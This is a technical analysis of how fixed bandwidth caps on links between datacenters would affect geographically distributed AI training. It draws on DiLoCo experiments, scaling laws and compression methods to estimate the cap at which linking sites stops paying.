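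Even with the slower cards, a developer's own equipment would not limit the bandwidth between sites. The smallest site in Epoch AI's plan, at 300 megawatts, has room for about 1,530 racks. The racks' ports could together carry 44 petabits per second, several times what the site's two links need. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, a common switch of the time, handles 51.2 terabits per second.

A pair of long-distance fibres can carry 51.2 terabits per second, using 64 channels of 800 gigabits each. The 6-petabit links need about 120 pairs, fewer than the 144 in an industry-standard 288-strand cable. With Streaming DiLoCo, the traffic would be 0.6 terabits per second, which fits in a single channel. A company free to lay its own fibre could therefore connect the sites for this low-communication version of the run very cheaply, but a company limited to 5 gigabits per second could not run it at all.

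Sites are also growing. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that xAI planned to expand its Colossus site in Memphis from 350 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts, and that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would grow from 240 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. Crusoe was building a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming that was designed to allow expansion to 10 gigawatts. Increasing a site's power four- or fivefold raises the bandwidth it needs by at least the same factor, unless the batch also grows. Newer chips raise it further.

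### Three years under a fixed cap

A cap written as a fixed number of bits per second becomes stricter as computing gets faster. How much stricter depends on the growth rate, and the table uses three assumptions for the speed of a whole run:

- **1.5-fold a year:** about the rate at which NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers improved from the V100 in 2017 to the H100 in 2022. This represents faster chips with no increase in their number.
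- **2.3-fold a year:** the rate that Epoch AI used for the total computing capacity of NVIDIA's installed chips.
- **4.5-fold a year:** the middle of Epoch AI's estimate for growth in the compute of frontier training runs from 2010 to 2024.

The calculation assumes that run length, tokens per parameter and the ratio of total to active parameters stay constant. Training data then grows with the square root of compute, and the critical batch size grows with its fourth root. The required bandwidth grows with computing speed to the power of 0.75.

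The utilisation columns are for a DiLoCo run that starts at 90% utilisation and whose chips wait for each exchange. In the last column, the developer also doubles the interval between exchanges and cuts updates from 4 bits to 2.

| Annual growth | Computing speed after three years | Bandwidth needed | Utilisation | Utilisation with longer interval and 2-bit updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | × 3.4 | × 2.5 | 78% | 94% |
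| 2.3-fold | × 12 | × 6.5 | 58% | 85% |
| 4.5-fold | × 91 | × 30 | 23% | 55% |

If only the chips improve, modest changes to the training method can offset three years of growth. If compute instead grows at the rate of frontier training runs, the same bandwidth cap becomes about 30 times as strict over that period, while doubling the interval between synchronisations and halving the precision of the data exchanged reduce the bandwidth needed by only a factor of four. These changes may also lower the model's quality, which the utilisation figures do not account for.

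A run that overlaps its exchanges with training can lose even more utilisation. If its traffic exactly fills the link at the start, and the synchronisation interval and precision stay the same, utilisation after three years would be 40%, 15% or 3% at the three growth rates. The developer would probably synchronise less often and accept a worse model rather than leave most of the chips idle.

The highest growth rate may overstate how much more bandwidth will be needed. Some of the past growth in training compute came from longer runs, which don't shorten the training steps and so don't raise the bandwidth needed. Developers may also put much of the extra compute into reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, which need far less bandwidth between sites.

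### Limits inside a site

Very large runs can also lose efficiency inside a site. Epoch AI's analysis of data movement found that utilisation falls beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that a "latency wall" makes three-month runs beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP impossible. The full model, in a paper by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, covers data moving within each GPU and between GPUs in a cluster. It does not include slower links between sites, so an analyst cannot use these thresholds to estimate how a bandwidth cap would affect training.

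To finish a larger run in the same three months, the developer has to divide each batch's arithmetic among many more chips, so each chip multiplies smaller matrices. Utilisation falls because the arithmetic shrinks with the cube of the matrices' width, while the data that the chip has to move shrinks only with the square. An H100 can do about 299 multiplications and additions on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so it needs square matrices with about 900 rows and columns to keep its arithmetic units busy.

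Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the limit on training compute at the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For H100s, the limit is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ for sparse ones such as mixture-of-experts models. The limits for the older A100 are higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10²⁹, because the H100's memory and network bandwidth improved less than its arithmetic speed.

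Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt training run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is above the H100 limit for dense models but below the limit for sparse models. Epoch AI assumes that each site can coordinate its own chips efficiently.

The latency wall comes from tensor parallelism, which divides each layer's arithmetic among several chips. The chips have to exchange results after every matrix multiplication. A model with 120 layers and two multiplications per layer needs 480 exchanges in each step, across the forward and backward passes. At 9 microseconds per exchange, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, however many chips the developer adds. With batches of 4 million tokens and 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest model a developer can train in three months has about 400 trillion parameters.

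Each delay is much longer between sites than within one. If the sites in the 10-gigawatt run used tensor parallelism to divide each layer between them, 480 delays of 24 milliseconds would add 11.5 seconds to every 4.8 seconds of computing. Developers therefore have good reason to keep tensor parallelism inside a site.

Larger batches raise the limit on training within a site far more than they reduce the bandwidth needed between sites. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph normally assume that batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. If it grew with the cube root, the limit for dense models on H100s would rise more than a hundred-thousandfold, from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. At the highest growth rate, the bandwidth required between sites would still increase about 20-fold over three years, compared with about 30-fold under the usual assumption.

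## Finding the cap at which linking sites stops paying

A developer gains from linking sites if the linked run produces a better model than the largest site could produce alone. For M equal sites, the test is

M × effective-compute multiplier > 1

Linking two equal sites beats training at one of them if the multiplier is above 0.5, and linking 23 equal sites does if it is above 0.043. If the sites are unequal, the multiplier has to exceed the largest site's share of the total compute. In the 10-gigawatt run that Epoch AI describes, the largest site would draw 800 megawatts, or 8% of the power, so the threshold is 0.08.

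This standard is easy to meet. Linking the sites also has to be better for the developer than training for longer at one site or giving some of the sites other work.

### One site training for longer

The largest site would need 1,250 days to do the computing that all 23 sites do in 100. It could probably train an equally good model sooner, because a slower site can use smaller batches. The 10-gigawatt run uses batches of the critical size, so by the rule from Bergsma and colleagues it needs twice the minimum number of tokens. With batches 8% as large, the single site would still take 4.8 seconds per step but would need only 1.08 times the minimum. That would cut its training time from 1,250 days to about 675.

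A bandwidth cap shortens the single site's catch-up time further, because the linked run then produces a worse model. If the linked run has a multiplier of 0.5, the single site catches up in about 340 days. At a multiplier of 0.15, it catches up in 100 days, so the other 22 sites add nothing. Allowing for batch size therefore raises the break-even multiplier from 0.08 to about 0.15.

### When an extra site pays

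An extra site is worth linking if it raises the product of M and the multiplier by more than the site would be worth in another use. Under the joint scaling law from Charles and colleagues, M sites are equivalent to about M^0.76 single sites, so the second site adds 0.69 of a site, the eighth 0.47 and the 23rd 0.36.

Tests with more copies give a less favourable result. Horoi and colleagues measured the losses when copies exchanged updates every 30 steps, and the table converts those losses into equivalent single sites using the data-parallel scaling curve.

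| Copies | DiLoCo, 178 million parameters | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 178 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 11 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 11 | 15 |
| 64 | 7.3 | 11 | 18 |
| 128 | 5.2 | Not tested | 18 |

With DiLoCo, going from 32 copies to 64 adds nothing, and in the smaller model it makes things worse. IsoLoCo raises the limit, but its last 64 copies together add less than the equivalent of one site. The peak would probably come at a higher number of copies for larger models and larger batches.

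Douillard and colleagues ran a more direct version of this test in 2023, in which each added site brought its own compute and text. The sites exchanged updates every 500 steps. Perplexity fell from 16.23 with one site to 15.18 with four, 15.02 with eight and 14.91 with 16, then rose slightly to 14.96 with 64. The model had only 150 million parameters, but its size was not the only limit, because a single copy trained for eight times as many sequential steps reached 14.72 with an eighth of the compute used by the 64 sites.

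The value of a site in other uses depends on the developer. A capped link hardly slows a site that generates data or attempts for reinforcement learning, since it needs only occasional refreshes of the weights. For a site that runs experiments, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

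Suppose a developer has eight sites in a training run, eight running experiments, and one to spare. Using the spare site for experiments would speed up software progress by 5%. If software progress normally made training four times as efficient in a year, the extra speed would be worth about 2% more effective compute after 100 days. Adding the site to the training run would give about 9% more by the joint law. The training run is the better use in this example, but better software also helps every later model. If a bandwidth cap reduced the gain from adding the site to the training run to 2% or less, the developer should use it for experiments.

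### The 10-gigawatt run under five caps

Sites that overlap their exchanges fully with training never have to wait, but they need an interval long enough for a whole update to cross the link:

H = bits per exchange ÷ (cap × step time)

At 4 bits per value, an update for 72 trillion parameters is 288 terabits. The table applies the formula to the 10-gigawatt run, which takes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds.

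| Cap on each link | H | Time between exchanges | Exchanges in the run | Has anyone tested this interval? | Estimated multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Tbit/s | 6 | 29 seconds | 300,000 | Yes, on far smaller models | 0.4–0.9 |
| 1 Tbit/s | 60 | 5 minutes | 30,000 | Yes, on far smaller models | 0.4–0.9 |
| 100 Gbit/s | 600 | 48 minutes | 3,000 | Similar ones, up to 1.5 billion parameters | 0.2–0.9 |
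| 10 Gbit/s | 6,000 | 8 hours | 300 | No (the longest is 2,000, at 150 million) | 0.1–0.9 |
| 1 Gbit/s | 60,000 | 3.3 days | 30 | No | 0.05–0.6 |

The ranges are rough estimates, and they are wide because nobody has trained anything like this model on slow links.

The low estimates assume that results from small models carry over unchanged. Interpolating between 16 and 32 copies of the 512-million-parameter DiLoCo model gives a multiplier of about 0.44 for 23 copies. The further penalty for longer intervals comes from the 178-million-parameter model with eight copies. Its loss was 2.950 at an interval of 30 steps, 2.957 at 60, 2.976 at 120 and 3.008 at 240. Beyond 240 steps, the low estimates add 0.032 to the loss each time the interval doubles, the same as the last measured rise.

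The high estimates assume that 23 copies of a very large model would keep 90% of their compute, close to the 94% measured for four copies at 10 billion parameters. They also assume that the harm depends on the share of the run that passes between exchanges, not the number of steps. The 178-million-parameter run lasted about 6,800 steps, so it had 227 exchanges at an interval of 30 steps and 28 at 240. At 10 gigabits per second, the 10-gigawatt run would have 300 exchanges, more than the small run had at its shortest interval. At 1 gigabit per second, it would have 30, about as many as the small run had at 240 steps, where the longer interval wasted a third of the compute.

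If the links had to carry every site's update separately, each interval would be about 11 times as long.

Late updates could do further harm. If the sites sent the model in 24 fragments, each fragment would take 25 steps to arrive with a bandwidth of 100 gigabits per second and 250 steps with 10 gigabits per second. The longest delay in the Streaming DiLoCo tests was 20 steps. Dividing the model into more fragments would shorten the delay.

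At 100 gigabits per second, linking all 23 sites is better than training at one site alone, even under the low estimate. The low estimate falls to the break-even multiplier of 0.15 at about 30 gigabits per second, and the high estimate falls to it somewhere below 1 gigabit per second.

Extra sites are harder to justify. On the low estimates, with 100 gigabits per second of bandwidth, all 23 sites together are worth about five average sites. Eight average sites would be worth 3.7 if they trained a smaller model with longer steps and exchanged updates every 270 steps. The remaining 15 would add the equivalent of little more than one average site, so the developer would do better to use them for something else.

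### Why a cap costs quality more than chip time

Suppose a link is already full and a new cap halves its bandwidth. If the sites keep the same interval between syncs, their chips sit idle half the time. If the sites double the interval instead, the chips stay busy but the model ends up slightly worse.

Horoi and colleagues tested DiLoCo with different intervals between synchronisations. Doubling the interval raised the loss most, by 1.1%, when it went from 120 steps to 240, which is equivalent to losing about 20% of the compute. By the same conversion, waiting for slower transfers would be better than doubling the interval only if doubling raised the loss by more than 3.4%. A developer will therefore usually respond to a stricter cap by synchronising less often.

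Utilisation alone does not capture most of the lost training efficiency. At 10 gigabits per second, the chips in the 10-gigawatt run could be busy all the time and still produce a model no better than one trained efficiently with a tenth of the compute.

### If the sites almost never exchange updates

In the extreme case, the sites would train separately for the whole run and average their weights once at the end. Douillard and colleagues point out that DiLoCo with a single exchange and plain averaging is the same as "souping", an existing way to merge separately trained models.

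Merging works because models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint tend to stay in the same low-loss region, so the points between them also have low loss. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. Sites that planned to exchange very rarely would therefore need to start from a model with some shared training. This matters much less when exchanges are frequent. In the 2023 DiLoCo tests, starting the copies from random weights worsened perplexity by only 0.1.

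Horoi and colleagues note that even when models start from the same point, a merged model often performs worse than each specialised model on that model's own task. A single exchange among 23 sites would combine many models after long separate training, and both factors increase interference between the models. But the sites would all be learning the same task, which should reduce the interference.

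Merging methods designed for a single use may not help much either. When Horoi and colleagues used one of them, TSV-M, for the repeated averaging in DiLoCo, the loss was 3.160, compared with 2.990 for plain averaging. But that test used short intervals, so TSV-M might do better after long separation.

These results put loose limits on the value of very rare exchange. The developer can always discard a bad merge and keep the largest site's own model, so the multiplier need not fall below that site's share of the compute, which is 0.08 in the 10-gigawatt run. The small run with 28 exchanges kept 66% of the compute it had with 227, and this sets the upper limit because a single exchange would almost certainly keep less.

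Plain averaging can come close to the lower limit even when done often. With 128 copies averaged every 30 steps and no outer momentum, the 178-million-parameter model ended with a loss of 3.601. Together, the copies were worth about 1.2 single sites.

### Smaller runs and stronger compression

The 10-gigawatt run is far larger than most current training runs. According to the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The 10-gigawatt run would use 500 times that amount.

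Scaling Epoch AI's plan down to 10²⁶ FLOP over the same 100 days gives a model with about 3.2 trillion parameters and steps of 22 seconds. The next table shows the cap for each interval in this smaller run. It also shows the caps for the 10-gigawatt run with the compression used for Covenant-72B, which sends about 0.22 bits per weight.

| H | 10-gigawatt run, 4 bits | 10-gigawatt run, 0.22 bits | 10²⁶-FLOP run, 4 bits |
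|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 Tbit/s | 550 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
| 60 | 1 Tbit/s | 55 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
| 600 | 100 Gbit/s | 5.5 Gbit/s | 1 Gbit/s |
| 6,000 | 10 Gbit/s | 0.55 Gbit/s | 0.1 Gbit/s |
| 60,000 | 1 Gbit/s | 0.055 Gbit/s | 0.01 Gbit/s |

A run with 1/500 of the compute can tolerate a bandwidth cap about 100 times lower. Linking two sites is worthwhile only if the multiplier is above 0.5. For the smaller run, linking two sites would clearly be worthwhile at 10 gigabits per second and, on the low estimates, would roughly break even at 1 gigabit per second.

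But a developer may have no reason to split a run of this size, because a site as fast as Epoch AI's estimate for Fairwater Atlanta could finish it alone in about four days. A cap on links would restrict such a run only if something also limited the size of single sites.

Stronger compression would give two sites the full 18-fold saving over 4-bit updates. In a ring of 23 sites, carrying the sparse updates separately could cancel most of that saving.

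Strong compression works badly with long intervals between exchanges, so a developer would do better to use the bandwidth it saves to exchange updates more often. On a link of 55 gigabits per second, two sites could exchange heavily compressed updates every 60 steps instead of 4-bit updates every 1,100 steps.

Some proposed caps are far lower than any in the first table. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) suggests 1 to 10 megabits per second between groups of chips, to allow companies to run finished models but not to train large new ones. At 10 megabits per second, sending a single 4-bit update for the 10-gigawatt run would take 333 days. Sending it within the 100-day run would require 33 megabits per second.

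The researchers tested their approach on only two machines with two GPUs each. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, synchronizing every 500 steps, cut traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts of traffic still far exceeded the limit. The researchers acknowledge that a developer could train for longer to make up for a cap, but they expect a reasonable limit to slow training prohibitively, for example 100-fold.

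### How low a cap has to be

One view is that only very low caps matter, because developers can keep combining methods that save bandwidth. In its article on training over the internet, Epoch AI notes that INTELLECT-1 used only two, synchronizing every 100 steps and sending updates in 8 bits. Using 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the values would cut traffic by another factor of eight. Epoch AI estimates that this would allow a model eight times as large, trained with 64 times the compute.

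That estimate is too generous. It leaves out the positions of the values sent, which would reduce the saving to less than fivefold, and the faster cluster that a larger run needs. Epoch AI accounts for the faster cluster elsewhere in the article, and by the same rule an eightfold saving permits a model only 3.4 times as large, with about 12 times the compute. Two well-known methods would still provide that large increase without any improvement in the links.

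Theory offers some support for much longer intervals. A model ten times as large trains best with about a sixth of the learning rate. Koneputugodage and colleagues derived a limit on how far a model's copies drift apart. Under that limit, if the gradient noise stayed the same, the larger model's copies could go 36 times as long between exchanges before drifting equally far apart. But the same drift might do more or less harm in a larger model.

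Simulations also suggest that most caps would do little. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) finds that bandwidth and memory have a significant effect only when there are many sites and both memory and bandwidth are limited. It relies on a simulator by Rahman, in which the penalty grows only with the logarithm of H, the number of steps between exchanges. A model with 250 billion parameters loses about 5% of the compute for each tenfold increase in H. The same rule would leave 69% of the compute if the sites made a single exchange after 1.8 million steps, but no research on merging supports a figure that high.

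The opposing view is that even moderate caps impose real losses, because nobody has shown that these methods work at the frontier. The largest models in controlled comparisons of loss had 15 billion parameters. Under a cap of 100 gigabits per second, the 10-gigawatt run would combine 23 copies, an interval of 600 steps, 4-bit updates that arrive late, and a mixture-of-experts model thousands of times as large as those. In tests of smaller combinations, some of these penalties made each other worse. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* itself says the overhead at frontier scale is unknown, and Epoch AI concedes that many of the methods have not been tested at scale or together.

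The first table may also understate how many steps are needed between exchanges. With the smaller critical batch size that Zhang and colleagues' definition implies, a cap of 1 terabit per second would require 300 steps instead of 60.

The two views partly address different questions. At 100 gigabits per second, linking the sites beats using the largest one alone on every estimate, but the run could lose four fifths of its compute. How much loss is acceptable depends on who is training the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a state determined to train a model could easily afford to pay 30% more to split a run across 20 datacenters, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.77. A company that could use the same chips to serve customers might accept only a much smaller loss.

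### The assumption that matters most

At 1 terabit per second and above, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the number of copies. Estimates for 23 copies range from 0.44 to 0.9, while the interval is short enough to cause little loss.

At lower caps, the interval between exchanges matters more. If the harm depends on the number of steps between exchanges, an interval of 6,000 steps leaves about a quarter of the compute that an interval of 30 would. If it instead depends on the share of the run between exchanges, an interval of 6,000 steps may lose almost no compute in a run of 1.8 million steps. The choice between these assumptions changes the multiplier fourfold at 10 gigabits per second and more than fivefold at 1 gigabit per second, so it has the largest effect on the cap at which linking sites is no longer worthwhile.

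Existing tests cannot settle the matter because their long intervals come from short runs. With 240 steps between exchanges, the 178-million-parameter model had only 28 exchanges, so its higher loss could come from either the long gaps or the small number of exchanges. The 2023 DiLoCo tests lasted 64,000 steps, and raising the interval from 50 to 1,000 steps increased perplexity by only 2.9%, equivalent to about a fifth of the compute. This penalty is smaller than the low estimates imply, which is some evidence that longer runs tolerate longer intervals. But Koneputugodage and colleagues found noticeable harm at an interval of 1,000 steps in larger models, without retuning the settings.

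A fairly small experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could train a 150-million-parameter model for 1.8 million steps, with an exchange every 6,000 steps, and compare it with data-parallel training of the same length. With batches of half a million tokens, each run would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, around 1/75 of the compute used to train INTELLECT-1. The experiment would test an interval three times as long as any tried so far, with enough exchanges to make the result informative, though it would not show how a 72-trillion-parameter model behaves.
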